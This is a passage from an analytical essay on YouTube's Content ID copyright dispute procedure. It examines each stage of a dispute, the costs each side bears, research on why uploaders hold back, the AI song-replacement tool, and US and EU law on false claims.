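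The procedure does badly by that definition, at least as written. In practice, uploaders win most of the disputes they file, but they dispute only about one claim in 200. The rules help explain both facts.

### From dispute to court

Suppose a pianist uploads her own recording of a Bach prelude, and a record label's claim takes the advertising money. Under YouTube's current rules, the case can go through these stages:

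| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What the uploader must provide | What the uploader risks | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Software, using the claimant's settings | None for starting a dispute | Nothing | The video's income or availability | The claim stays |
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | A reason | A removal request and a strike | The claim expires |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | Sometimes a one-time verification | A removal request and a strike | The claim expires |
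| Removal request | YouTube, which checks that the request is complete and doesn't look abusive | Immediate, or 7 days if the claimant chooses | Nothing | The channel, if this is the third active strike | The video stays down |
| Counter notification | YouTube screens it, then the claimant chooses whether to take legal action | 10 US business days | Full legal name, address, phone number and a sworn statement | A lawsuit | The video returns |
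| Court | A judge | Set by the court | Evidence | Damages and legal costs | The uploader can lose by default |

At each stage of a dispute, the party who has to respond loses if they don't. This rule is fairly even-handed, except that the claim takes effect before anyone can object, so the uploader always has to act first.

The pianist begins by giving a reason. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* lists three examples of valid reasons: she has all the necessary rights, a copyright exception covers her use, or the system made a mistake. She can't withdraw the dispute once she has sent it. The label then has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it, send a removal request or let the claim expire. According to *Review and take action on claim issues*, YouTube's guide for claimants, the label can't revive a claim it has released or let expire.

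YouTube leaves the decision to the claimant, saying it can't judge ownership, licences or fair use. That explanation is reasonable when the dispute depends on a private contract. It is less convincing for obvious mistakes, such as a claim to a Haydn composition or to a man's own voice, which a YouTube employee could recognise without deciding a difficult legal question.

If the label reinstates the claim, the pianist can appeal, although YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says some uploaders must first complete a verification. The label then has seven days to respond. Before July 2022, claimants had 30, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven*.

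An appeal also prevents the label from keeping the claim just by insisting on it. The label must either give up the claim or reject the appeal, and rejecting the appeal sends YouTube a removal request. YouTube argues that this makes claimants review the case more thoroughly, because a removal request is a legal step. A label that wants the advertising money also gains nothing by removing the video that earns it, which may help explain why uploaders won 75 per cent of their appeals in 2025.

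The label can still try to make the pianist back down. AWAL's *What to Do When You Receive a Message About an Appealed YouTube Claim* describes one way to do this. AWAL, a music distributor, makes claims for its clients and asks them to review any that an uploader appeals. Clients can choose a "delayed takedown", which keeps the claim active for seven days. If the uploader doesn't cancel the appeal in that time, the video comes down and the channel gets a strike. AWAL tells clients to choose this only if they own exclusive rights and the uploader has no permission. Those conditions are sensible, but a fair use can meet both.

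An uploader who cancels an appeal can't appeal the same claim again. Her legal remedy is a counter notification, but YouTube doesn't accept one during the seven days. Even if she is sure of her rights, she must wait until the removal and the strike have taken effect.

If the claim blocks her video, she can skip the dispute and start with an appeal. This cuts the maximum total wait for the claimant's responses from 37 days to seven, but the claimant's first refusal can then lead to a strike.

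The counter notification is the first objection that the claimant can't simply reject. Once YouTube forwards it, the claimant has 10 US business days to show that it has taken legal action. YouTube says a lawsuit must ask a court to stop the alleged infringement, not just to award damages. If the claimant sends no evidence by the deadline, YouTube restores the video, but may take it down again if the evidence arrives late.

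Under YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, an uploader who wants this protection must give her full legal name, physical address and phone number, and YouTube must share the notification with the claimant. She must also accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court, even if she lives abroad. A lawyer can send the notification for her and keep her details private, but most people would have to pay for that. The allegations against Christopher Brady show why she might worry about sharing these details.

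Some rules make strikes less dangerous. YouTube may clear a strike once it forwards the counter notification. Members of its partner programme get seven extra days before termination after a third strike, and YouTube suspends the termination if forwarded counter notifications bring the number of strikes below three. But these protections depend on YouTube accepting the counter notification, and it rejects most of them, including both of Samantha Shokin's.

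If the label took all the time allowed at every stage and the pianist always replied the same day, the process would take about 58 days: 30 for the dispute, seven for the appeal, seven for a delayed removal and about 14 for the counter notification. YouTube's review would add to that. The video would stay up for most of this period if the label had chosen to monetise it.

*Copyright Gossip* (Kaye and Gray, 2021) quotes a YouTube statement that its contracts with certain music owners can require it to keep a video down after a counter notification. In those cases, YouTube said, appeals and counter notifications may be unavailable. An uploader can't see these contracts, so she may not know whether they apply to her until she tries to object.

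### The burden on each side

Claimants and uploaders face very different costs, even though each can lose by doing nothing:

| | Claimant | Uploader |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per claim | Almost nothing for an automated claim, and one click to reinstate all the disputed claims on a video | Time to find the claim, learn the rules and explain the objection |
| Result of doing nothing | Loses a claim 30 days after a dispute or seven days after an appeal | Keeps the claim indefinitely |
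| Information | Its own contracts and reference file, plus the uploader's stated reason | The claimant's name and the part of the video that matched |
| Time | Up to 30 days, then seven | Can dispute at any time, but loses some income by waiting more than five days |
| Exposure to penalty | Can lose access to Content ID for repeated errors, and is liable for knowingly false removal requests | Can get a strike, lose the channel after three, or face penalties for abusing disputes |
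| Access to a human | Its own staff make the decision | Depends on whether the claimant's staff respond |

The difference in effort between claiming and disputing matters most when a claim is worth little. A label can set a rule once and apply it to thousands of videos, but each uploader has to work out whether a particular claim is wrong. If a claim takes $3 from a video and disputing it would require half an hour, the uploader might sensibly let it stand. A claimant with 10,000 wrong claims of that size would collect $30,000, even though no uploader lost enough to make a dispute worthwhile.

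YouTube has designed parts of the process to make claimants think before they reject a dispute or appeal. Claimants can release claims on many videos at once, but they can reinstate claims in bulk only within a single video and must reject appeals one at a time, so releasing claims takes less work than upholding them.

Claimants have more information than uploaders. They can sort disputes by the uploader's reason, such as fair use or public domain, and by the type of match. The uploader can't see the reference file, which was also unavailable for the audit. Our pianist would struggle to prove that the label's recording isn't hers without hearing it.

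The two sides also swear to different things under penalty of perjury. An uploader who sends a counter notification swears that she believes the removal was a mistake, so she takes a legal risk on the central question of the dispute. The sender of a removal request swears only that it may act for the owner.

YouTube's penalties are also more precise for uploaders than for claimants. Three strikes within 90 days can end a channel. Claimants who repeatedly enter inaccurate timestamps for manual claims can lose the manual tool or their partnership with YouTube, but YouTube doesn't say how many errors that takes. A fixed number might be unfair to large claimants, because a company with millions of claims will make more mistakes than one with a few hundred. A published limit on the share of a company's claims that can be wrong would avoid that problem.

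YouTube doesn't mediate disputes over claims. It does review removal requests and counter notifications, and has historically scrutinised uploaders more than claimants. According to EFF, in 2017 YouTube rejected or questioned removal requests for about 300,000 of 7 million videos, or roughly 4 per cent, but rejected two thirds of counter notifications. Some of that difference is probably justified, because professional claimants know how to complete a form and many uploaders misunderstand copyright. But a badly written objection fails even if the removal was wrong.

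### The case for the procedure

YouTube can fairly say that its rules are generous to uploaders in one important respect, because a claimant who does not answer a dispute loses the claim. A procedure designed only for copyright owners would reject any dispute the claimant left unanswered. Google's *Transparency Report* describes uploaders as "empowered to push back" and points out that most disputes end in their favour.

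In a small study by Berkowitz, the uploader won all 29 disputes, 21 of them because the claimant didn't answer in time, so a first dispute looks worth the risk for anyone with a clear case. Uploaders won 67 per cent of their disputes in 2025, so no more than a third can have led straight to a successful removal request. The true share is probably much smaller, because a claimant that is earning money from a video can reinstate its claim and keep earning, and so has little reason to remove the video.

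If a claimant ignores a dispute, the uploader wins by default after 30 days, but the reference file isn't corrected. Another pianist could receive the same claim and have to wait another 30 days. A claimant who releases a claim can also exclude the part of the file that caused the match, which should prevent the same mistake in future.

A monetised video can stay up during a dispute while YouTube holds the advertising money, so an uploader who acts quickly loses little by waiting. But a claimed Short of one to three minutes stays blocked until someone resolves the claim. If it comments on that week's news, winning the dispute after 30 days is worth very little.

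The decision to appeal is harder, because a refusal now brings a removal request. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *v* what the uploader gains by winning, and *L* what a strike would cost, including the greater danger of losing the channel. If we ignore the time it takes, an appeal is worthwhile only if:

*pv* > (1 − *p*)*L*

At the 2025 success rate of 75 per cent, an appeal is worthwhile only if a strike would cost the uploader less than three times what she could win. If a video has $50 left to earn, she should appeal only if avoiding a strike is worth less than $150 to her. For someone who lives off a channel, $150 seems very low. She could rationally decide not to appeal a claim she knows is wrong, even though three quarters of appeals succeed.

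This calculation overstates the danger when a claimant delays the removal, since the uploader can cancel the appeal and avoid the strike. Her own chance of winning could also be much better than average. Still, it shows why a high success rate doesn't by itself make a procedure accessible, since the size of the possible loss can matter more than its probability.

### Why people hold back

Some claims go undisputed because they are correct, such as a claim against a holiday video set to a hit song. People with good cases also hold back. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, suggest four other reasons why complaints about takedowns are rare. The content may not be worth the trouble, or people may assume that their accuser knows the law better, expect the platform to refuse, or fear that it will retaliate.

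Their own experiment tested the effect of expecting a refusal. They recruited 148 students in the Netherlands for a game that reproduced the incentives of a takedown system without mentioning copyright. One player acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. A "yes" represented taking content down and a "no" leaving it up. The other player, the creator, had 30 seconds to study the same maze.

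Half the mazes had a solution. Each time the platform wrongly left content up, its risk of losing everything it had earned over five rounds rose by ten percentage points. It lost nothing directly by wrongly taking content down, but any takedown cost the creator four tokens. The creator could spend two tokens on a complaint, which had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the platform. The platform could then reverse its decision or keep it.

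The players acting as platforms learned to remove too much. In the group that kept these rules throughout, 28 per cent of decisions were wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42 per cent in the last 15. By then, 72 per cent of the mistakes were wrongful takedowns. Creators learned to complain less, objecting to 20 per cent of takedowns in the early rounds and 12 per cent in the later ones.

For the last part of the game, the researchers let the other group appeal to an outside body. A creator whose complaint failed could pay five more tokens for a ruling. If she won, the takedown was void and the platform had to pay her eight tokens, more than she had spent on complaining. Creators in this group now complained about 44 per cent of takedowns, and 75 per cent of cases ended correctly, compared with 58 per cent in the group without outside review.

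Most of that improvement came from the outside rulings. The platforms' first decisions became more accurate for easy mazes but not for hard ones. The researchers had also programmed the outside body never to make a mistake. No real tribunal could identify every fair use correctly, so 75 per cent is an optimistic result.

The drop in complaints is also less surprising given the original rules. A complaint cost two tokens, had a one in four chance of succeeding, and could recover at most four tokens, so on average it returned no more than one token for every two spent. The experiment therefore shows that people learn to give up on a complaint procedure that isn't worth using, and return to it when it becomes worthwhile. It doesn't show how many uploaders on YouTube have given up for that reason.

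This may not be the main reason few uploaders dispute Content ID claims, because their disputes succeed about two thirds of the time, far more often than complaints did in the game. Uploaders might still expect to lose, since most dispute too few claims to learn the odds from experience. YouTube could test whether this expectation deters them by showing the success rate next to the dispute button.

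Interviews give stronger support to fear of a strike as a reason people don't dispute claims. EFF's white paper has case studies of three established YouTubers: the video essayist Harry Brewis, the music reviewer Todd Nathanson and the film critic Lindsay Ellis. Each had at least 300,000 subscribers, so they were not new to the rules. EFF argues that a dispute can make matters worse by drawing a company's attention to a video that only software had previously examined. The company can then send a removal request at any point.

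Confusion about the rules makes this fear worse. The Engelberg Center did not appeal because it was unsure whether one video could produce several strikes at once. YouTube now states on its help pages that a video can produce only one strike at a time. The risk is therefore smaller than the Center feared, but uploaders have to find this rule to know that.

Kaye and Gray searched YouTube for English-language videos about copyright claims and strikes and analysed 144 that creators had posted between 2017 and 2019. Creators gave an opinion of YouTube's enforcement in 83 of the videos, and 75 of those were negative. They gave an opinion of copyright law in only 29, and about half of those were negative. The creators seem to have objected more to how YouTube enforces copyright than to copyright itself.

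These videos explain the choice uploaders face between losing income and risking a strike, but the 75 out of 83 figure doesn't show how most uploaders feel. Uploaders who accepted a routine claim have little reason to make a video about copyright strikes. The researchers' search terms also favoured people with a problem.

*Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) provides the best evidence about people outside that group. Penney combined a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 people with an analysis of 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received copyright removal notices. He concluded that such notices may discourage people from a range of online activities, and that women and people with less money are probably affected most. Telling people about their legal rights can reduce this effect.

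As Penney explained to Lumen, the survey asked people to imagine receiving a copyright notice or a similar personal legal threat. People don't always act as they predict, and a legal threat is more frightening than an email saying that a record label will collect the advertising money. His results therefore apply more directly to removal requests than to ordinary Content ID claims. They may still explain why some people stop before an appeal, which could lead to a removal request.

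His finding about legal information also suggests an inexpensive reform. YouTube already warns uploaders about the penalties for abusing disputes and the risk of a strike. It could explain just as prominently that a new performance of an old work belongs to the performer, or that claims expire when the claimant doesn't answer. Some people would misuse this information to dispute correct claims, but claimants could still reject those disputes. People with good cases and little legal knowledge would gain the most.

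People often have more ordinary reasons for not disputing a claim. The guitar teacher Tomo Fujita never does because the process takes too long, according to Berklee's *Fair Play*. He gives up the advertising money and uses YouTube to attract students to his own paid website. Adam Neely spends many hours on each of his music videos, and Fujita said this is why Neely does dispute claims. Neely has also turned to the membership site Patreon for a steadier income.

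Fujita's choice is sensible and doesn't depend on fear or ignorance, so making strikes less threatening wouldn't persuade everyone to dispute wrong claims. When the sum is small, the only effective protection may be to prevent the error or have someone else look for it. Fiala and Husovec suggest letting users refer cases cheaply to charities, which could combine many small complaints that nobody would pursue alone.

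None of this research measures which reason is most common among people who have received a wrong claim. Researchers could find out by checking a random sample of claims and asking the uploaders why they did or didn't object. Until then, the most plausible explanation is that small stakes and lack of knowledge keep people from filing a first dispute, while the risk of a strike keeps them from appealing.

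### Complaining in public

Some uploaders try to reach a person outside the official procedure. In *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein analysed 135 videos from 2019 to 2023 in which creators complained about copyright enforcement. Many described long appeals, risks to their privacy and unhelpful replies from YouTube. Some asked their viewers and other creators to spread the complaint, but almost nobody suggested leaving YouTube.

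A public complaint can work as an informal appeal because a company that could safely ignore one person may respond when thousands of people see what it has done. Sony released its claim on pianist James Rhodes's performance of Bach after he complained on Twitter, and Media Nov answered Shokin only after a journalist contacted it. Public pressure can also lead YouTube to address a wider problem. In 2016, its policy team acknowledged the community's concerns in response to a campaign against Content ID started by a creator called the Nostalgia Critic.

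This appeal depends on attention. About half of the 135 videos had more than 50,000 views, but 40 had 10,000 or fewer. Men made 101 of the videos and women made 13. That imbalance could partly reflect who makes videos about YouTube or how the researchers searched, but it is still a concern because Penney found that legal notices probably discourage women more than men. If so, the people most likely to keep quiet would also be the least represented among those who complain publicly.

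Publicity is also a poor way to decide who is right. A popular creator can mobilise viewers against a claimant who has a good case, and Hallinan and colleagues note that other researchers worry about callouts turning into harassment. Companies under pressure have a reason to settle the most publicised complaints first, whatever their merits, so an uploader with a strong case but only 200 subscribers gets little help from publicity.

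### Replacing the song

YouTube has recently made it much easier to give in to a claim. On 3 November 2026, it extended a music generator in its "Replace song" tool to creators in most countries outside the European Economic Area, after launching it in the United States earlier in the year. According to *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026), an uploader with a claim on her video's music presses "Create" and receives four AI-generated instrumental tracks, each three minutes long. She chooses one, adjusts it to fit and saves the video. Once the new track has completely replaced the claimed audio, YouTube removes the claim automatically.

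This is a good solution for many people. Someone who used a pop song as background music without permission can keep the video, its views and its future income without paying for a licence or waiting for the claimant. The tool can remove the music while keeping other sound, so a person who talked over the song does not have to record everything again. It also helps copyright owners by removing their music from videos whose makers had no right to use it.

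The tool is much less useful when the claim is wrong. It would replace our pianist's performance of Bach with an unrelated instrumental, so her hands would no longer match the sound. Someone discussing a song would lose the example. YouTube warns that uploaders can't undo the edit, so anyone who later discovers she had a good case can't simply restore the original.

People can still dispute a claim, but replacing the song with the tool takes a few minutes and carries no risk of a strike, while a dispute can take 30 days and may lead to one. More people with good cases will probably choose to replace the music, especially if they care more about the video than the song. The reference file will then stay as it was, and YouTube will count the claim as undisputed.

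YouTube could make contesting an obvious mistake nearly as easy by offering a button for "this is my own performance of a public domain work" and sending those cases to a reviewer who would compare the two recordings. Claimants would reasonably object that some uploaders would lie, so YouTube would need penalties for false statements. It would also have to pay for the reviewers, whereas the AI tracks resolve a claim without anyone having to decide whether it was right.

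## Who answers for a wrong claim and what the uploader gets back

An uploader can get her video and its advertising money back without anyone admitting a mistake, explaining it or facing consequences for it. Redress is anything that remedies a wrong, such as reversing a decision, paying compensation or correcting the record. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. When a claim lapses because the claimant ignored the dispute, the uploader gets redress but nobody has to account for the claim. In the MediaMuv fraud, a court held two men accountable by sending them to prison, but ordered them to repay only about a seventh of what they had taken.

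### What YouTube pays back

Suppose a pianist uploads a recording that earns $100 a day in its first week and $10 a day after that, for a total of $1,000 in 37 days. A record label wrongly claims it on the first day. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, YouTube holds the advertising money during a dispute if both sides want to monetise the video. If the pianist disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim began. If she takes longer, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of her dispute, and the label keeps the earlier earnings.

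The pianist wins in all three of these cases, but she gets very different amounts:

| What happens | Pianist receives | Label receives | Nobody earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label monetises the video and she disputes at once | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The label monetises the video and she disputes after a week | $300 | $700 | $0 |
| The label blocks the video, she disputes at once, and the claim expires after 30 days | $70 | $0 | $930 |

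The last row assumes that the video returns to the $10 a day it would have been earning by then. A Bach recording might still attract its first audience a month late, but a commentary on that week's news probably wouldn't.

If the label rejects the dispute, a new five-day limit applies to the appeal. Suppose the pianist disputes at once and the label rejects the dispute after 30 days, when YouTube is holding $930. If she waits more than five days to appeal, YouTube releases that money to the label, and winning the appeal gets her only what the video earns from then on. YouTube's rules on held revenue include no procedure for recovering money already paid to a claimant.

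Uploaders fared worse before November 2016, when a disputed video earned nothing for anyone. YouTube acknowledged that this was especially frustrating when a claim proved wrong after a video had drawn its first few days of views. Tubefilter reported that YouTube chose five days for the new system because most disputes arrive within that time. The rule therefore protects most people who dispute a claim, but not someone who is travelling or who spends a week learning about copyright before risking an objection.

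During a dispute, the video's revenue also disappears from the uploader's statistics. In one of YouTube's examples, an uploader disputes a claim on 12 July, wins on 6 August and sees the figures some time between 10 and 20 September. An uploader deciding whether to risk a strike by appealing may therefore have to guess how much money is at stake.

Held revenue does not compensate an uploader for the hours spent on a dispute or the views lost while a video is down. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* recounts that in 2008 YouTube removed several of John McCain's presidential campaign videos after doubtful copyright complaints. The campaign had a strong fair use argument for its short clips of debate footage, but it had to wait ten days to get the videos back. Its lawyer told YouTube that "10 days can be a lifetime in a political campaign". A reversal can clear a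 strike, but it can't undo what the uploader did because of the strike, such as accepting a different wrong claim to avoid a second strike.

### Who can blame whom

After Content ID claimed SmellyOctopus's voice for CD Baby, another user told YouTube that false claims should carry real penalties. According to EFF, YouTube replied that CD Baby hadn't initiated the claim and that Content ID had made the mistake. That was fair to CD Baby, which hadn't asked for a match with a stranger's microphone test. But YouTube leaves disputes to claimants because it says it can't judge them. If claimants aren't responsible for claims the software makes in their names either, an uploader has nobody to hold to account. An uploader can't get an explanation or compensation from software, so if Content ID is to blame, YouTube has to answer for the mistake because it designed and runs the system.

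YouTube can reply that claimants supply the rights information and choose what happens to matching videos, and that it built the system voluntarily. In a court filing, YouTube (2022) said that it had gone "far above and beyond its legal obligations" to help copyright holders and had spent well over $100 million on tools such as Content ID. But according to Grosse Ruse-Khan, YouTube keeps around 40 to 50 per cent of the money from claimed videos. If it keeps a similar share when the rest goes to the uploader, a wrong claim costs it little, and it has no strong financial reason to find out who is right.

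A claimant can blame a wrong claim on its own records. In *Record Label Sends Bogus Takedown Notice, Defeats 512(f) Claim Anyway*, the law professor Eric Goldman describes how this worked for Universal Music Group (UMG). The producer Jordan Jenks had licensed a beat to the musician Jordan White, who used it in his song "Oi!". The same beat appeared in "Right Now", a song featuring the rapper Playboi Carti. UMG owned the recording of "Right Now" but not the beat. One of its employees heard the beat in both songs, assumed that "Oi!" infringed, and had it taken down.

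White sued and argued that he had discussed his licence with several people at UMG. In August 2024, a federal court ruled that UMG wasn't liable because the employee who sent the notices hadn't been part of those conversations. Goldman objects that UMG had apparently failed to track which parts of its recordings it owned, and that it should bear the consequences. That seems fair to me, because only UMG could have fixed its records.

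A rights administrator, such as a distributor that runs Content ID for thousands of musicians, can blame its clients for a wrong claim, because it usually knows only what they have told it about their rights. In the MediaMuv case, the clients had forged the documents. The clients can reply that the administrator chose the settings and answers the disputes. The uploader sees one name on the claim and has no contract with either.

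Dividing the work this way makes some sense, because the label knows its contracts and YouTube knows its software. Responsibility could be divided the same way, with YouTube answering for matches to the wrong work, and claimants and their administrators answering for claiming rights they don't own or forgetting permissions. But someone would first have to establish what went wrong in each case, and nobody has to do that when a claim is released or expires.

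Platforms sometimes sue dishonest claimants themselves, as YouTube did with Christopher Brady. In 2024, Google won a court order against people who had not answered its lawsuit, which accused them of using false copyright complaints to target 117,000 items in its search results. Such lawsuits hold claimants accountable, but only when the platform chooses to sue.

### What American law requires of a claimant

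Congress gave uploaders a remedy in Section 512(f) of the copyright statute, which imposes liability for the resulting damages on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. It also covers uploaders who lie in a counter notification. The committee behind the law was "acutely concerned" that platforms should not disable material without proper justification, according to a Senate report that EFF (2020) quoted to Congress.

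The leading case on the rule concerns a 29-second video that Stephanie Lenz posted in February 2007, which showed her young children dancing in a kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered Prince's compositions, had an assistant search YouTube for his songs every day and pick out videos that made significant use of them. The assistant's guidelines didn't mention fair use. Universal put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200 videos, and YouTube removed it. Universal objected to her first counter notification because she had not sworn it properly. She found a lawyer who worked for free, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it.

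The Ninth Circuit held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015) that claimants must consider fair use before they send a removal request. It held that the law authorises fair use, rejecting Universal's argument that fair use merely excuses an infringement. However, a claimant who considers fair use needs only a sincere belief that the video infringes, even if the belief is wrong. The court added in its original opinion that this consideration "need not be searching or intensive", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Dancing Baby Grooves to Mixed Victory* (2015).

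The judges disagreed about how to treat claimants who don't check for fair use. The majority wanted a trial on whether Universal had formed any belief about fair use. It accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth could count as knowledge, but only if Universal had believed there was a high probability that the video was fair use. Lenz hadn't shown that. Judge Milan Smith would have ruled for her without a trial. In his view, a claimant makes a knowing misrepresentation if it vouches for something while knowing that it has no idea whether it is true. His test would put much more pressure on companies that send notices in bulk. The parties settled in 2018, so no jury decided the question.

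The Channel 781 ruling of August 2026 shows how little checking the majority's test can require. An employee of the Waltham station read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject, and decided that clips without editing or commentary didn't qualify. EFF points out that he overlooked how short the clips were and that they showed public meetings, both of which favour fair use. The court replied that the law doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". It also held that a wish to censor the group would not matter, even if the group could prove it. In *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, Goldman considers the case an excellent illustration of why most such lawsuits are futile.

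Judges themselves disagree about fair use, and some owners would stop reporting real infringements if they had to pay for every mistake. These are respectable reasons to protect reasonable mistakes, but the sincere belief test protects unreasonable ones too. As a result, a company has a legal reason to do some checking but almost no legal reason to do it well.

### Why uploaders rarely collect damages

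An uploader who can prove dishonesty still faces obstacles. In a 2025 case about washing machines, a court held that Section 512(f) covers false statements about infringement but not about who owns the work. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for perjury for falsely swearing to act for an owner. Other courts may read Section 512(f) more broadly. When Bungie won its case against Nicholas Minor in March 2024, the judge counted his false claim to be acting for the company against him.

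Courts have also held that Section 512(f) overrides state laws that an uploader might otherwise sue under, such as those against interfering with someone's business. An Oregon court ruled this way again in September 2026. The same month, a Texas court ruled that the section allows only damages and legal costs, so an uploader can't use it to get a court order against future false notices.

The amount at stake is often too small to justify a lawsuit. Lenz's video carried no advertisements, and the court had to decide whether she could recover anything. It allowed nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a wrong. *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* (Goldman) describes a rare trial victory in a dispute over replacement stickers. The court put sales at about 8.3 a day, with an average profit of $8.46. A product selling at that rate would lose roughly $2,100 in profit in a month offline. *Viral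 DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that another court awarded $12,000 in damages and $34,000 in legal fees for false notices after the defendant didn't respond. A winner can recover the fees, but must first find a lawyer willing to take the risk. The plaintiff in another case ended up paying the defence $91,000.

Copyright owners who sue can choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss, while an uploader must prove the losses a false notice caused. The Copyright Claims Board is cheaper than court, but its page *I Want to File a Misrepresentation Claim* says that statutory damages aren't available there for misrepresentation either. The Board also can't hear a claim against a false claimant abroad.

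The successful cases tend to have unusual facts. Goldman (2024), in *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, attributes Bungie's victory to Minor's admissions, which supplied the proof of knowledge that plaintiffs normally lack. He also describes a dispute between two sellers of ovulation tests in which the court was willing to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The court let the accused seller's claim go ahead because the only wording the tests shared seemed to be medically and legally required. If more courts followed that approach, careless claimants would face a greater risk of liability.

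### Why the law barely reaches Content ID

None of these rules normally applies to a Content ID claim. Section 512(f) punishes misrepresentations made under Section 512, but Content ID claims are made under YouTube's private agreements. The main American remedy for false copyright notices is therefore unavailable for over 99 per cent of the copyright actions on YouTube. It applies if the claimant sends a removal request, for example by rejecting an appeal, but very few disputes reach that stage.

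Zapata-Kim (2016), in *Should YouTube's Content ID Be Liable for Misrepresentation*, argues that a match has the same effect as a removal request and that the law should treat it as one. YouTube would have to consider fair use before acting on a match, or lose its safe harbour. The comparison is convincing when a claim blocks a video but weaker when the video stays up. The proposal would also require YouTube's software to judge fair use, which a matching system can't do.

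Suing the platform is also difficult. Erik Mishiyev, a YouTuber, sued YouTube for $720,000 and other relief after it removed his videos and refused his counter notifications. YouTube pointed to its terms of service, which let it remove content "without prior notice" and "in its sole discretion". The court accepted that YouTube could remove his videos and didn't have to restore them, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Fights Off Lawsuit Over Retaliatory Copyright Strikes* (2020). Goldman explains in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that the statute doesn't force platforms to honour counter notifications and only protects those that do from being sued over the removal. YouTube's American terms also exclude liability for lost profits and cap other liability at the greater of $500 and the amount it paid the user in the previous year.

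Mishiyev later sued the record companies, alleging losses of more than $400,000. The court threw out his state-law claims but let the Section 512(f) claim continue, although it thought his videos were probably not fair use (Loeb & Loeb, *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc*, 2024). A sincere belief would still be a complete defence for the companies, but it couldn't end the case before any evidence came in.

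The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* changes platforms' incentives more than uploaders' rights. Platforms obey doubtful notices partly because they fear losing the safe harbour. Cox had lost it, and a jury then awarded the music companies $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court rejected the legal basis for that verdict. It also explained that the safe harbour is only a defence, so failing to qualify for it doesn't make a company liable. A platform that sides with an uploader against a weak notice should therefore face less risk than before.

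YouTube probably benefits less from the decision than Cox does. An appeals court had already found that Cox did not profit directly from infringement, because its customers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. YouTube earns advertising money from individual videos and can take them down, so copyright owners could still sue it on that basis. The decision gives YouTube more freedom to reject bad notices, but it does not give uploaders the right to make YouTube reject them.

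### What European law adds

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive imposes the filtering duty but also protects uploaders. Under Article 17(7), platforms' efforts against infringement must not stop people from uploading lawful material, including quotations and parodies. Article 17(9) requires a fast and effective complaint procedure for blocked or removed uploads. Copyright owners must justify their requests to block or remove material, and human reviewers must check decisions on complaints. Users must also have access to an out-of-court procedure and to the courts.

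Poland asked the European Union's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. In April 2022, the Court upheld the duty in *Poland v. Parliament and Council*, but only because of the safeguards that come with it. Platforms must ensure that lawful uploads are protected, but need only make best efforts to stop infringement. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Platforms also don't have to block an upload if identifying it as infringing would require their own independent legal assessment. The complaint procedure is an additional safeguard, so a platform can't justify blocking too much by promising to fix it later. The Court did not say how many mistakes a filter may make.

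Germany turned this into a more precise rule. Platforms there must normally keep a "presumably lawful" upload online while they decide a complaint about it. An upload qualifies if it uses less than half of someone else's work (or a whole image), combines it with other material, and either uses only a small amount or carries the user's statement that the law permits the use. Up to 15 seconds of music or film counts as small if the uploader earns little or nothing from the upload. A critic who plays a minute of a four-minute song could mark the video as a quotation and keep it online until the platform decides the complaint, which it must do within a week.

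This makes the owner wait instead of the uploader. In the piano example, the uploader's video is blocked for its first week while the claimant decides, but a German owner may have to tolerate an infringing clip for that week. The law limits the damage by letting trusted owners have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it, the presumption is clearly wrong and the upload would seriously harm the work's commercial value.

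As Grosse Ruse-Khan feared, these rules do little about monetised claims. The Digital Services Act may help more. Its Article 17 requires platforms to explain restrictions, including those on payments. Article 20 gives users six months to complain for free about platforms' decisions, including limits on monetisation, and platforms can't rely on software alone to decide those complaints. But it is unclear how far these rights apply to Content ID, because the Act leaves the EU's copyright rules in place and YouTube could argue that a claim is the claimant's decision, not its own.

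Article 21 comes closest to the independent review that YouTube's own procedure lacks. A user can take a dispute to a certified body, usually for little or nothing, and the platform pays the user's fees if the user wins. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Like the success rate of YouTube disputes, the 52 per cent figure is not an error rate. The data also cover all kinds of content, not just copyright, and leave out YouTube.

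The bodies' decisions don't bind the platform. And because the dispute is between the user and the platform, the label that made a wrong claim may never have to explain it. Article 23 deals with such claimants more directly: platforms must warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a time. This could restrain a persistent offender, but it doesn't compensate anyone, and a Content ID match may not count as a notice.

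In *Algorithmic Enclosure?*, Frosio argues that the danger comes from using automation without proper safeguards, not from automation itself, and he counts weak remedies among the main design failures. The European rules support his view that lawmakers have a choice. They also show that uploaders can have a right to complain, even to an independent body, while claimants face no consequences for wrong claims.

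### The copyright owners' case

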